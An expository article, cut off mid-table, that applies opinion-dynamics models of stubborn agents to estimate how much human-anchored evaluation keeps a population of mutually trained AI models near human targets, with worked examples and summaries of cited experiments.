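# How many human-anchored evaluators keep a population of mutually trained models aligned

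## Models that learn from one another and evaluators that do not

Mutual training means repeatedly updating several AI models on data, labels or rewards that the others produced. One company's language model may train on web pages that another company's model wrote, or on a third model's judgment of which of two answers is better. People still supply part of the training signal by writing text, rating answers, and producing the labels developers use to train automatic graders. Models are taking over more of this work, and it is not obvious how small the human share can become before the population of models moves away from what people want.

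Research on social influence has studied an older version of this problem. In a network of people who adjust their opinions to one another, a few members, called stubborn agents, may influence the rest without ever changing their own minds. A human-anchored evaluator plays the same role in a population of models. It is a person, or a frozen grader fitted to human labels, whose judgements do not change in response to the models. Several decades of mathematics from that research can therefore be applied to evaluators, provided that each term has a counterpart in training.

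### How models come to train on one another

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and models now write a good deal of the web. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Chavda (2026) found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in one in ten of 10,000 pages from July 2026. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the share was over one-third. It varied by domain, from about 1% on .edu and .gov to 4.6% on .org and around one in ten on .com. The sample came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, traced subsets of that archive in the training data of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Google's PaLM, among others. Two companies can therefore train on each other's output without ever exchanging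 a file. How much they do so is harder to say, because Pew's figures count pages, whereas developers filter and reweight what they scrape.

Distillation is more direct. A developer trains one model, the student, on answers generated by another, the teacher. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the examples of Orca, which was fine-tuned on responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Phi-3, a small model that relies heavily on text from larger ones. These examples date from 2023 and 2024. Newer cases are less well documented, partly because developers disclose less. Vu and colleagues note that white papers since 2023 generally omit the composition of the training data. Distillation alone is one-way, since it does not return Orca's text to GPT-4. It becomes mutual when the student's output reaches the teacher's next version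 some other way, such as through the web. Until then, the teacher is also a stubborn agent, but it is not human-anchored.

In the channels so far, models imitate text, but models can also supply the verdicts used in training. Much of a language model's later training uses preference labels, which record which of two answers is better. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judge models often produce these labels. It describes Meta-Rewarding, a method Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which a single model writes several answers, ranks them as a judge, and then compares alternative rankings as a "meta-judge" to produce training data for the judge. Human-ranked responses give the model its initial ability to judge, but after that the loop runs on the model's own verdicts. A judge of this kind is no longer an anchor, even if it started from human labels,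 because it changes along with the model it is judging.

Models can also reward one another. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel of Peers* (2025), each member of a group of image-and-text models scores the others' answers between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity. The judging models rely only on their internal knowledge, and their scores become training rewards. In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (2025), two models compete by answering the same instruction, the other models score both answers, and every model trains on the resulting preferences. A model's scores carry more weight after it wins and less after it loses. The trained models beat their starting versions and four self-alignment baselines on 10 of 12 tasks and datasets, by 7.0% on average, which gives developers a practical reason to train models this way. But these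 results don't show where a group that grades itself would drift over many rounds.

### Averaging, and members who do not average

The simplest account of a group whose members influence one another is that everybody averages. The psychologist John French proposed it in 1956: at each step, a person moves to the mean of the opinions on display. French wanted a measure of social power, meaning how much one person's starting view counts in the group's final one. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot allowed unequal weights, as a procedure by which experts could pool their probability estimates. The DeGroot rule, in the notation of Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, is

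x_i(t+1) = sum_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is the opinion of member i after t rounds, and w_ij is the weight that member i gives to member j. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one for each i. A member may give weight to its own previous opinion. Because every new opinion is an average of old ones, no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions. In most connected networks, the members converge on a single value. The rule includes no standard outside the group, so the quality of the final agreement depends entirely on the starting opinions and the weights.

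This tendency to agree bothered the psychologist Robert Abelson, who asked in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting divisions seen in real communities. Michael Taylor's model offered one answer by adding "communication sources", such as mass media, whose opinions stay constant while everyone else's change. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that each source is formally a member of the network who listens to nobody, which makes it a stubborn agent. If two stubborn agents hold different opinions, full agreement is impossible.

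Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, gave the idea the form that most later work uses. In their account the outside conditions that first shaped a person's opinion continue to act on it in every later round, alongside the influence of other people. French's and DeGroot's models come out as limiting cases, in which the outside conditions lose their weight. In current notation the Friedkin-Johnsen rule is

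x_i(t+1) = λ_i × sum_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − λ_i) u_i

where λ_i, between 0 and 1, is the member's susceptibility to influence and u_i is a fixed opinion. By tradition u_i is the member's own starting opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo drop that assumption and let u_i come from the media or some other external source. The application to AI needs this freedom, because the human target is usually not the place where a model happened to begin.

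Physicists developed the idea of stubborn agents separately and called them zealots. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) traces them to work by Serge Galam and Serge Moscovici in 1991. The word "zealot" came from work on the voter model, in which each person holds one of two opinions and repeatedly copies a random neighbour. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mauro Mobilia (2003) described a zealot that still interacts with its neighbours and can adopt their view, but has an extra tendency to flip back to the opinion it favours. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, are therefore not quite right to credit him with introducing agents whose opinions are immutable. Later work usually studied fully inflexible zealots.

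Noorazar (2020), in *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics*, found that researchers used "leader", "media", "stubborn" and "inflexible" for the same thing. The paper also distinguished fully stubborn agents from partially stubborn ones, which give their initial opinion some weight in every round. A human-anchored evaluator is fully stubborn. A model that takes part of its signal from such an evaluator looks partially stubborn, but the fixed opinion belongs to the evaluator.

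### The update rule and its counterpart in training

Writing h_i for 1 − λ_i and a_i for the fixed opinion turns the Friedkin-Johnsen rule into the update for a population of models:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − h_i) × sum_j w_ij x_j(t) + h_i a_i

| Symbol | In a social network | In a training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| t | a round of discussion | a round of training, such as one iteration of a peer-reward loop or one new model version |
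| x_i(t) | the opinion of member i | the position of model i on one value dimension, for example the percentage of borderline requests it refuses |
| w_ij | the weight member i gives to member j | peer weight: the fraction of model i's peer-supplied text, labels or rewards that comes from model j |
| h_i | the weight on the fixed opinion | anchor share: the fraction of model i's training signal that comes from human-anchored sources |
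| a_i | the fixed opinion | the human target for model i on that dimension |

The distance between x_i and a_i is the model's alignment error. Drift, b, is the bias away from the human target that a round of peer-supplied signal adds. In the update above, b is zero, so models pass on their positions without distortion.

Why should training look like averaging at all? For imitation there is a fairly direct argument. In the framework of Wei and colleagues, model i maximises the likelihood of its real data plus λ_i times the likelihood of synthetic data, and w_ij is the probability that a synthetic sample comes from model j. (This λ_i is a ratio and can exceed one, so it is not the susceptibility in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule.) Suppose that people refuse borderline requests at rate a_i in the real data. A model that fits its training mix perfectly will refuse at the rate found in the mix, which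 holds one part real data to λ_i parts synthetic:

x_i(t+1) = (a_i + λ_i × sum_j w_ij x_j(t)) / (1 + λ_i)

This is the update rule with h_i = 1/(1 + λ_i). With three parts synthetic data to one part real data, the anchor share is 0.25. Vu and colleagues use α for the fraction of new, machine-made data in each update, so their human-made fraction is 1 − α. The argument is weaker for judges and rewards. A model trained to score well with a judge may not end up with the judge's habits, and it can overshoot them. Even for imitation, a real model fits its data imperfectly and generalises from one topic to another, so whether trained models do average has to be tested by experiment.

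Two rounds worked by hand show how the rule behaves. Suppose there are three models, and let x be the percentage of borderline requests that each refuses. People want each model to refuse 20 percent, so a = 20 for all three. The models start at 20, 50 and 80. Each divides its peer weight equally between the other two, and their anchor shares are 0.4, 0.2 and zero.

| | h | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
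|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 20 = 47 | 0.6 × 39.5 + 0.4 × 20 = 31.7 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 | 0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 20 = 36.8 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 80 | 35 | 45.5 |
| Average | | 50 | 42 | 38 |

Model 1 starts exactly on target and has the most human signal, but the first round moves it 27 points away because 60% of what it learns comes from models at 50 and 80. Although Model 3 gets no human signal directly, its alignment error falls from 60 to 25.5 because some of the other two models' human signal reaches it through them. Further rounds lead to a convergence point, a set of positions that another round would not change.

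With every h at zero, the same three models move to 65, 50 and 35, and then to 42.5, 50 and 57.5. The gap between the highest and the lowest halves each round while the average stays at 50. The models will soon agree almost perfectly on 50, which is 30 away from what people want, and a developer who measured only their agreement would not detect the problem.

### Three meanings of "human feedback"

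The meaning of the anchor share depends on what is counted as human, and the literature uses "human feedback" and related phrases for different things.

One is reference data, a fixed body of human-made data that developers mix into every training round. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes it from two kinds of model-made data, raw outputs and outputs that people have selected, and gives the three kinds mixing weights that sum to one. The weight on real data is the reference share. Reference data does not change with the models, so it anchors them, but only to whatever people happened to write. If the texts imply a refusal rate of 40 and people want 20, a model with equal shares of reference data and human ratings has an effective anchor at 30, ten points too high even before its peers have any effect.

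Human labels are ratings of particular outputs or judgements that one answer is better than another. Unlike reference data, they can cover behaviour that no human text contains, because raters judge the models' current outputs. A grader fitted to such labels and then frozen also belongs in this category. It applies a constant standard to new outputs, including any errors it picked up in fitting. Labels are the closest match to the term h_i a_i.

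In curation, people choose which model outputs developers keep for the next round. These people may have the same preferences as the raters, but they can choose only from what the models wrote. If all the candidates refuse a request, no choice among them will teach the next version to answer it. Curation therefore has no fixed a_i that pulls equally hard wherever the models are, and it has to be modeled separately, as selection. A curated fraction of 0.2 is not equivalent to an anchor share of 0.2.

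### Why a head count is not a weight

The update rule contains h_i, a share of the training signal, rather than the number of evaluators. The number of evaluators can be large while h_i is small, or the reverse.

Suppose 100 people write 100 preference labels each, while AI judges write 990,000. If every label counts equally, the anchor share is 1%. Hiring another 100 people raises it to about 2%. Counting each of the original human labels ten times instead raises it to about 9%. The developer could also train a grader on the original 10,000 labels, freeze it, and use it in place of the AI judges. Nearly all of the signal would then be human-anchored without any new hires, but the result would depend on how faithfully the grader reproduces the labelers' preferences.

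Influence also depends on position in the network. Proskurnikov and Tempo work through one of French's examples, in which three people in a row each repeatedly average their own opinion equally with those of their immediate neighbours. Their final agreement weights the starting opinions 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so the middle person has 1.5 times the influence of either of the others. Likewise, a small anchor share in the training of a model whose output everyone else uses would have more influence than the same share in a model at the edge. In Hunter and Zaman's model of opinion change, applied to Twitter networks of tens of thousands of users, a small number of stubborn agents could noticeably shift the opinions of the rest if they targeted the right accounts.

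Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, showed that a few zealots on each side are enough to prevent consensus. The fraction needed to hold the majority below a given size shrinks as one over the square root of the population, so a population 100 times larger needs a fraction only a tenth as large. This does not show that a handful of human evaluators could keep many models near a target, which is much harder than preventing consensus. The number of zealots also determines their influence in the voter model, because everyone is equally likely to copy any of their contacts. In a training pipeline, the developer sets the evaluators' weight and can set it close to zero however many evaluators there are.

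## Where a population of models settles

After ten rounds, the three models in the worked example are at 22.2, 22.7 and 23.1, close to their shared target of 20. Further rounds bring them closer, and if all three were at 20, another round would leave them there. We can solve for this convergence point with algebra, without running the rounds.

### Solving for the convergence point

Let x be the list of all the models' positions and a the list of their targets. W is a table in which row i holds the peer weights of model i. H is a table with the anchor shares on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the same kind of table with ones on the diagonal. The update for the whole population is then

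x(t+1) = (I − H)W x(t) + H a

Putting the convergence point x* on both sides and solving gives

x* = (I − (I − H)W)^(−1) H a

The factor H a is what the evaluators contribute directly in one round, each target multiplied by its anchor share. The factor (I − H)W is what one round of peer training passes on: W averages the peers, and I − H scales the result down to the share of the signal that peers supply. The inverse is the matrix counterpart of division, and it adds up everything that later follows from the direct contribution. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, write the same solution as a series. In the notation used here it is

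x* = H a + (I − H)W H a + ((I − H)W)² H a + …

The first term is the human signal a model gets from its own evaluators. The second is the human signal that reaches it through one other model, the third through two, and so on.

The formula depends only on the targets, the anchor shares and the peer weights, not on the models' starting positions. Mutual training eventually erases the effect of those positions, so a developer cannot secure a population's long-run position by starting the models off well aligned. Proskurnikov and Tempo also show that, for each model, the formula's weights on the targets are never negative and sum to one. Every model therefore ends at a weighted average of the targets, within their range.

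A model can end up giving more weight to another model's evaluators than to its own. Suppose Model 2's evaluators want a refusal rate of 50 and Model 1's still want 20. The anchor shares stay at 0.4, 0.2 and zero, and each model still divides its peer weight equally between the other two. The formula then gives refusal rates of 26.6, 32.4 and 29.5 for Models 1, 2 and 3. Model 2 gives 59% of the weight to Model 1's evaluators and 41% to its own. Model 3, which has no evaluators, gives 68% to Model 1's.

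Ghaderi and Srikant give each agent a loss that grows with the square of the distance between its current opinion and both its neighbours' opinions and its own fixed opinion. The averaging rule is then the agent's best response to the others. If each model's training loss has this shape, x* is also the point at which no model could lower its own loss by moving alone. Proskurnikov and Tempo add that this point does not minimise the group's total loss.

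### Which models the human signal reaches

The formula gives a unique answer only if every model has a chain of influence leading back to some anchor, either directly through its own evaluators or through any number of peers. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for stability. The review *Opinion dynamics* calls an agent without such a chain "oblivious". Oblivious agents follow the plain DeGroot rule among themselves, so the same set of anchors can lead to many different outcomes, depending on where those agents began.

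In a population of three models, B and C each train on an equal mix of their own output and the other's, with no human data, and have settled at 70. The third model, A, gets a tenth of its signal from evaluators who want 20 and the rest from B, so it will settle at 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 70 = 65. The closed pair acts on A as a stubborn agent with nine times the evaluators' weight. A's evaluators have no effect on B or C, because neither trains on A. The same is true of one-way distillation, where human feedback given to the student does not change the teacher.

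If C now receives an anchor share of just 0.01, with the same target of 20, all three models will converge to 20, but the pair's error will take about 138 rounds to halve.

The condition is easiest to meet in a strongly connected network, where influence can travel from any member to any other. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) restates the standard result that opinions in such a network converge as long as at least one member is stubborn to some degree. Web text may connect models in this way.

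Anchors also stop a population from oscillating. Two models that each train only on the other's latest output will swap positions forever. This is the smallest case of a failure that Ghaderi and Srikant describe for rings with an even number of agents. If either model has an anchor share of 0.1, the errors shrink by 10% every two rounds and the swapping dies out.

### Tracing a position back to its source

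Each anchor's weight in the formula is the probability that a random walk starting at model i stops at that anchor. With probability h_i, the walk stops at model i's own anchor. Otherwise it steps to one of the peers that model i learned from, choosing peer j with probability w_ij, and the procedure repeats from there. Model i's convergence point is the average of the anchors' positions, using these weights.

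This works because the walk follows the training signal backwards. Model i's position comes partly from its evaluators and partly from its peers, whose positions come from their own evaluators and peers. The stopping probabilities satisfy the same equations as the positions at the convergence point. Ghaderi and Srikant prove the result for social networks by giving each partially stubborn agent an extra node that represents its fixed opinion. In the example with two targets, a walk from Model 3 first goes to Model 1 or Model 2 with equal probability. It is twice as likely to stop on a visit to Model 1 as on a visit to Model 2, and it ends at Model 1's evaluators 68% of the time.

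Proskurnikov and Tempo show that when all members are equally stubborn, the average influence of each member's fixed opinion equals that member's PageRank, the measure Google used to rank web pages. PageRank models a surfer who follows links and occasionally jumps to a random page. The chance of a jump corresponds to h, and Google set it to 0.15.

Human influence also becomes more indirect as anchor shares shrink. If every model has the same share h, the walk takes an average of (1 − h)/h steps between models before it stops, which is 9 steps at h = 0.1 and 99 at h = 0.01. At h = 0.01, most of what a model learns about human preferences has first passed through dozens of other models.

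### One evaluator is enough in the end

If all the anchors hold the same position, every model converges to it, because it makes no difference where the walk stops. This holds for any peer weights and any population size, provided that each model can be traced back to an anchor. One evaluator who gives feedback to one model can therefore eventually align a whole strongly connected population. This requires that peers pass positions on without drift.

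Ghaderi and Srikant treat it as obvious that if all the stubborn agents hold the same opinion, everyone else ends up holding it too. Their comparison with an electrical circuit helps show why. When influence between neighbours is symmetric, the final opinions equal the voltages in a circuit where each stubborn agent is a voltage source. If all the sources have the same voltage, no current flows, and every point in the circuit is at that voltage.

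*Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) shows that a population converges to a stubborn agent's opinion even if only one ordinary agent gives that opinion any weight, as long as the ordinary agents are strongly connected. An earlier proof had assumed that every ordinary agent did so. The paper also studies a version closer to training on samples, in which agents see only their neighbours' random yes-or-no actions, and a neighbour's opinion is its probability of choosing yes. The population still converges to the stubborn agent's opinion, in the sense that the probability of any given deviation from it goes to zero.

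However, their stubborn agent always takes the same action, like an evaluator who wants every request of a certain kind refused. If the evaluator instead wanted 20% of them refused, the evaluator's examples would be a random mix of refusals and answers, and the models' refusal rates would keep fluctuating around 20%. Large samples in each round would keep the fluctuations small.

The models also don't have to update in step. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models pairs of agents that meet at random times, with one agent moving part of the way towards the other at each meeting. If the stubborn agents who influence an agent all agree, its belief converges to theirs with probability one. If they disagree, the agent's belief never settles, but its average over time converges to the value that the random walk gives. This irregular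 timing is closer than common rounds to how developers release models.

### How long alignment takes

The population can take a long time to settle. When every model has the same anchor share h and the same target, only the human part of the signal, not peer averaging, reduces an error that all the models share. Each round multiplies that error by 1 − h.

| Anchor share h | Rounds to halve the error | Rounds to cut it to a tenth |
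|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 229 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,301 |

Whether 69 rounds is slow depends on what a round is. A peer-reward loop might complete them in one training project. If each round is a new model version, and a developer releases one every three months, halving the error takes about 17 years, and people may well want something different by then.

When anchor shares are unequal, the average share is a good estimate of how fast the error shrinks in a well-mixed population. Suppose 20 models each draw their peer signal equally from all 20, including their own previous version. If one model has an anchor share of 0.2 and the others have none, the average share is 0.01. The average error then shrinks by 1% per round, exactly as it would if every model had a share of 0.01. Even in the less regular three-model example, where the average share is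 0.2, the error eventually shrinks by 21% per round.

Population size therefore affects how quickly the models settle, although it doesn't affect where they settle. If one model among 1,000 has a share of 0.2 and the rest have none, the average share is 0.0002, and the error takes almost 3,500 rounds to halve. Increasing that model's share can shorten this time only to a limited extent, because the share cannot exceed one.

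The models also agree with one another long before they agree with people. If the 20 models start at an average of 50 and the target is 20, then after one round 19 are at 50 and the anchored one is at 44. Over the next 69 rounds they stay within six points of one another, while their average error only falls from about 30 to 15.

Ghaderi and Srikant derived general results on how this time grows with the number of agents, n, when the number of stubborn agents is fixed. The error shrinks geometrically, and they take the convergence time to be 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the factor that the error is eventually multiplied by in each round.

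If every agent is connected to every other, the time grows in proportion to n when the stubborn agents never change their opinions, and in proportion to n² when they are only partially stubborn. The n² comes from defining a partially stubborn agent as one that gives its fixed opinion a constant weight and each neighbour a weight of one, so its anchor share falls as it gains neighbours. A team's anchor share would fall in the same way if the team wrote the same number of labels every round while each new peer added more machine-written data. If the anchor share is held constant instead, the time grows in proportion to n, as in the well-mixed example.

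Convergence time scales differently with the number of agents, n, in other networks. If a fully stubborn agent sits at the centre of a star and the rest listen only to it, the time does not grow with n. On a ring, where each agent hears only its two nearest neighbours, it grows at most as n². Without stubborn agents, a fully connected group settles in a time that does not depend on its size, whereas a ring takes time of order n². Dense connections thus help models agree quickly, but they also make a single evaluator only one of many agents that each model listens to.

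### When the network is known only roughly

Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot fill in the table W for today's models. If all evaluators share a target and their signal reaches every model, W affects only how fast the models settle. If the evaluators' targets differ, W also affects where the models settle.

Acemoglu and colleagues studied networks in which a random walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point long before the walk reaches a stubborn agent. Nearly every agent in such a network ends with the same mix of influences and therefore nearly the same average belief, which reduces the detail needed to predict where the population settles. In their examples on random networks of 100, 500 and 2,000 agents with two opposed stubborn agents, the average beliefs bunched more tightly as the network grew. The result fails for two dense groups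 joined by a single link, a case that matters for polarization. It also covers only each agent's average belief and its variance, so agents can still disagree at any given moment.

The second result concerns networks for which only the probability of each link is known. *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* (Wang, Xing and Johansson, 2024) compares the final opinions on a randomly drawn network with those on the "expected" network, which replaces each link by its probability. If the stubborn agents are well connected to the rest, the gap shrinks roughly as the square root of (log n)/n, where n is the number of agents. In simulations with between about 55 and 3,000 agents, a tenth of them stubborn, the gap fell at close to that rate. In other simulations with 500 agents, half of them stubborn, the probability of links between stubborn and ordinary agents affected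 the gap more visibly than the probability of links within either group.

This suggests that in a large population of AI models, a survey of who tends to train on whom could replace an exact map of the training links. But the theorem assumes that links are symmetric and independent, while distillation often runs one way and many developers may choose the same teacher. It also provides little assurance about a market with ten major developers, because the gap is small only when n is large.

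### What the linear rule assumes

The formula treats the peer weights as fixed, but in practice they can change. In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, for example, a model's scores count for more after it wins. Changing weights do little harm if every model has its own evaluators. If those evaluators share a target, the largest error still shrinks each round by a fraction at least as large as the smallest anchor share, however the weights change. When a population depends on a single evaluator, a change in the weights can break the chain linking some models to that evaluator.

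The problem is harder when weights depend on the positions themselves. Noorazar surveys "bounded confidence" models, in which agents ignore opinions too far from their own. In one of them, opinions range from 0 to 1, agents ignore anyone more than 0.1 away, and the population ends in about five clusters. A training pipeline might act similarly if it discarded examples to which the current model assigned low probability, and an evaluator far from the models could then lose all influence. Noorazar also describes work on such a model in which a stubborn agent sometimes attracted fewer agents when it sent its signal more often. Under the linear rule, by contrast, raising an anchor share never reduces that anchor's weight.

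The rule also covers only one value dimension at a time. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe an extension to several topics, in which an agent's opinion on one affects its opinion on another. The conditions for stability remain the same, but the convergence point can move even if all evaluators agree. Suppose people want models to refuse at a rate of 20 and add warnings to answers at a rate of 60, and the anchor share is 0.1 throughout. If a tenth of each model's peer-supplied signal about refusals reflects the warning rate, the refusal rate settles at 39 instead of 20, while the warning rate still settles at 60.

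The rule also assumes that models copy one another without error. At an anchor share of 0.01, human signal passes between models 99 times on average, so an error of 0.1 points in the same direction in each copy would put the population about ten points off target.

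## Whether models trained on one another behave like averaging agents

The formula for the convergence point assumes that training works like averaging. The update rule for imitation comes from the training framework of Wei and colleagues, who arrived at almost the same formula for networks of generative models. Their experiments with image models and two other groups' experiments with language models show how closely real training follows the formula.

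### Averaging derived from a training objective

Wei and colleagues describe each model by the average features of its outputs. If the feature is whether an answer is a refusal, the average is the model's refusal rate. F_data lists these averages for each model's real data, and F lists them for the models' outputs at the convergence point. Λ is a table with the ratios of synthetic to real data, λ_i, on its diagonal, and L is I − W. If every model reproduces its training mix exactly, then

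F = (I + ΛL)^(−1) F_data

The paper does not mention Friedkin and Johnsen, so the link to their rule has to be derived separately. With h_i = 1/(1 + λ_i), as before, the table of anchor shares H is (I + Λ)^(−1), and I − H is (I + Λ)^(−1)Λ. Therefore

I − (I − H)W = (I + Λ)^(−1)(I + Λ − ΛW) = (I + Λ)^(−1)(I + ΛL)

Inverting this and multiplying by H gives

(I − (I − H)W)^(−1) H = (I + ΛL)^(−1)(I + Λ)(I + Λ)^(−1) = (I + ΛL)^(−1)

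The Friedkin-Johnsen solution multiplies the targets by the left-hand side, so the two formulas give the same convergence point when each model's real data is its target.

In an example from the paper, two models have real data at 1 and −1, and each trains on equal parts of its own real data and the other's output. They settle at 1/3 and −1/3. With nine parts synthetic data to one part real data, they would settle at 1/19 and −1/19. The models become very similar but not identical, because each still trains on some of its own real data.

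The full formula also includes a fitting error for each model, which acts like drift because it is added again every round. Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error, but the limit is loose. It always exceeds the largest gap between the model's real data and the output of any peer it trains on, so even a model that learned nothing from its peers' data would stay within it.

### When retraining magnifies a disturbance

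Under the linear rule, a model never passes on more of a disturbance than it receives, because the weight on its peers, 1 − h_i, is at most one. Retraining a real model can magnify the disturbance. Wei and colleagues measure this with a local amplification factor. In simplified notation, it is

β_i = λ_i s_i / (c_i + λ_i (c_i − e_i))

Here c_i is how sharply the fit to the real data worsens as model i's parameters move away from the best fit, and s_i is how strongly a change in a peer's parameters shifts model i's training signal. The term e_i accounts for how the peers' output distorts c_i, and grows with the gap between that output and the real data. If e_i is zero and s_i equals c_i, β_i is λ_i/(1 + λ_i), or 1 − h_i, the same as for an averaging agent. If s_i is instead 1.5 times c_i, β_i reaches one at λ_i = 2, which is an anchor share of one third.

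Under their theorem, a convergence point is stable if the spectral radius of diag(β)W is below one. The spectral radius is the factor by which each multiplication by a matrix eventually grows or shrinks a disturbance. The result is local, meaning that models return to the convergence point after a small disturbance, provided that such a point exists. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so models that violate it may still settle.

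Feedback cycles matter because a disturbance can return to the model it came from. The gain of a cycle is the geometric mean of the factors β_i w_ij along it. Suppose two models train only on each other, with amplification factors of 2 and 0.4. The gain is about 0.89, so the pair is stable even though one model doubles any disturbance that reaches it. If that model instead drew 60% of its synthetic data from its own previous output, that loop would have a gain of 1.2. A single cycle with a gain of one or more violates the condition, regardless of the rest of the network. A longer cycle is no worse than a short one if each step has the same gain.

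Wei and colleagues conclude that the strongest cycle mainly determines the spectral radius. Their calculations support this for isolated models but not for dense networks, where many weak cycles can add up to the effect of a strong one. In a fully connected network of four linear models, the strongest cycle had a gain of only 0.225, while the spectral radius of diag(β)W was 0.900.

The same calculations show that a network can also stabilize an unstable model. The output of one of the four models moved the models trained on it 1.8 times as far as plain averaging would. When each model trained only on its own output, the system became unstable once the synthetic share passed 0.556, so it needed an anchor share above 0.444. In the three connected networks, an anchor share of 0.14 to 0.18 was enough because the other models diluted the error.

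### How similar the models become

Wei and colleagues define diversity as the average squared distance of the models' positions from the group's mean. If peer weights are symmetric, all models have the same λ and there is no fitting error, they prove that

output diversity ≤ real-data diversity / (1 + λμ_2)²

μ_2 is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, and it is small when the network consists of parts that are only weakly linked. For the pair whose data are at 1 and −1, μ_2 is 2 and λ is 1, so the limit is one ninth of the original diversity, which is exactly the diversity that remains after the pair moves to 1/3 and −1/3.

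In a group where every model draws equally on all the others and itself, μ_2 is 1 and the limit is h² times the original diversity. At an anchor share h of 0.1, the models keep at most 1% of that diversity, so typical distances shrink to at most a tenth of their original size. Two equal groups that are well mixed internally but take only 1% of their peer signal from each other have a μ_2 of 0.02. At the same anchor share, they could keep up to 72% of their diversity.

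The result does not hold for one-way links such as distillation. For directed networks, Wei and colleagues prove a more general upper bound on diversity, but it is always at least twice the original diversity, so it cannot establish that diversity shrinks. Averaging can even increase diversity. Suppose nine of ten models have real data at 0 and the tenth has real data at 1. If the tenth trains only on itself, four of the others train almost entirely on the tenth, and the other five train on one another, half the population ends up near 1. Diversity rises from 0.09 to almost 0.25, although every model stays between 0 and 1.

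### Four image models in four networks

Wei and colleagues tested the theory by training four pretrained image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The generators were of two types, diffusion and flow matching, which both turn random noise into an image. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and then trained on a 10,000-image mix of real and synthetic data. The researchers compared isolated models that reused their own output, a ring with weak links, the same ring with stronger links, and a network with shorter cycles.

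When all four models had the same real data, raising the synthetic share worsened image quality in every network. The two rings deteriorated differently from each other. So did the isolated models and the weak ring, although a cruder stability measure based only on the size of W did not distinguish them. This fits the claim that both the pattern and the strength of links matter. However, the paper gives no estimates of β for these image models, so the experiment does not test the stability threshold.

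To study diversity, the researchers gave the models different real data. One model had all ten classes, and each of the others had only cats and deer, dogs and frogs, or horses, ships and trucks. Increasing the synthetic share generally made the connected models more alike, and the strong ring lost diversity faster than the weak one, as expected from averaging.

Some results fit the averaging account less well. Averaging implies that isolated models stay at their own real data whatever the synthetic share, so their diversity should not change. Their diversity did not fall on CIFAR-10, but Wei and colleagues attribute this to instability rather than useful specialisation. In a parallel experiment on two-dimensional points, the diversity of isolated models sometimes rose at high synthetic shares because each model broke down in its own way. A measure of diversity alone cannot distinguish useful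 specialisation from this kind of breakdown.

Shorter cycles were associated with less damage on CIFAR-10 but sometimes sped up the damage on the two-dimensional data. The effect of density is also unclear. The paper's main text describes the short-cycle network as less dense than the rings and reports that it lost diversity more slowly. The appendices describe the same network as fully connected and report that it lost diversity rapidly on the two-dimensional data. The image experiments appear to be single runs, so small differences between networks are hard to interpret.

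### Language models that pool their output

Vu and colleagues studied a simpler network, in which all models add their output to a common pool and everyone trains on it. Each model also keeps its original human-made data, some of it public and some private. Their theory covers linear regression models and tracks how much each model's expected estimate depends on each body of original data. With these weights in a table M_t, the recursion is

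M_t = P + Q M_(t−1)

P is the direct contribution of the original data in a round, and Q is the contribution that comes through the previous generation of models. If the spectral radius of Q is below one, M_t converges to (I − Q)^(−1)P. This has the same form as the Friedkin-Johnsen solution, with Q in place of (I − H)W and P in place of H.

Suppose two models are each trained on a mix of one half synthetic data, one quarter public data and one quarter their own private data. If all the datasets cover the same inputs equally well, each model ends up weighting the public data by 1/2, its own private data by 3/8 and the other's private data by 1/8. Each model is thus influenced by private data that its developer never had access to.

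If the datasets cover different inputs, the weights also differ from one input to another. A model with no data on a subject has an anchor share of zero for that subject, even if most of its training mix is human-made, and it learns about the subject only from its peers. A single anchor share per model is too coarse to describe this variation. Vu and colleagues prove that learning from peers can make all the models' estimates unbiased, even when some started out biased because of gaps in their data.

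The experiments used OPT-350m, a language model with 350 million parameters, and the versions of Llama 3.2 with one billion and three billion parameters. In each pair, one model's private data was science questions and the other's was school mathematics problems. The public data was book text. In each round, each model was fine-tuned from its previous version for 100 steps on 12,500 examples. The table gives prediction losses, where lower is better, at the start and after 15 rounds. The reference share is one minus the synthetic share.

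| | Start | Synthetic share 0 | Synthetic share 0.5 | Synthetic share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OPT-350m, science questions** | | | | |
| Science model | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Mathematics model | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **OPT-350m, mathematics problems** | | | | |
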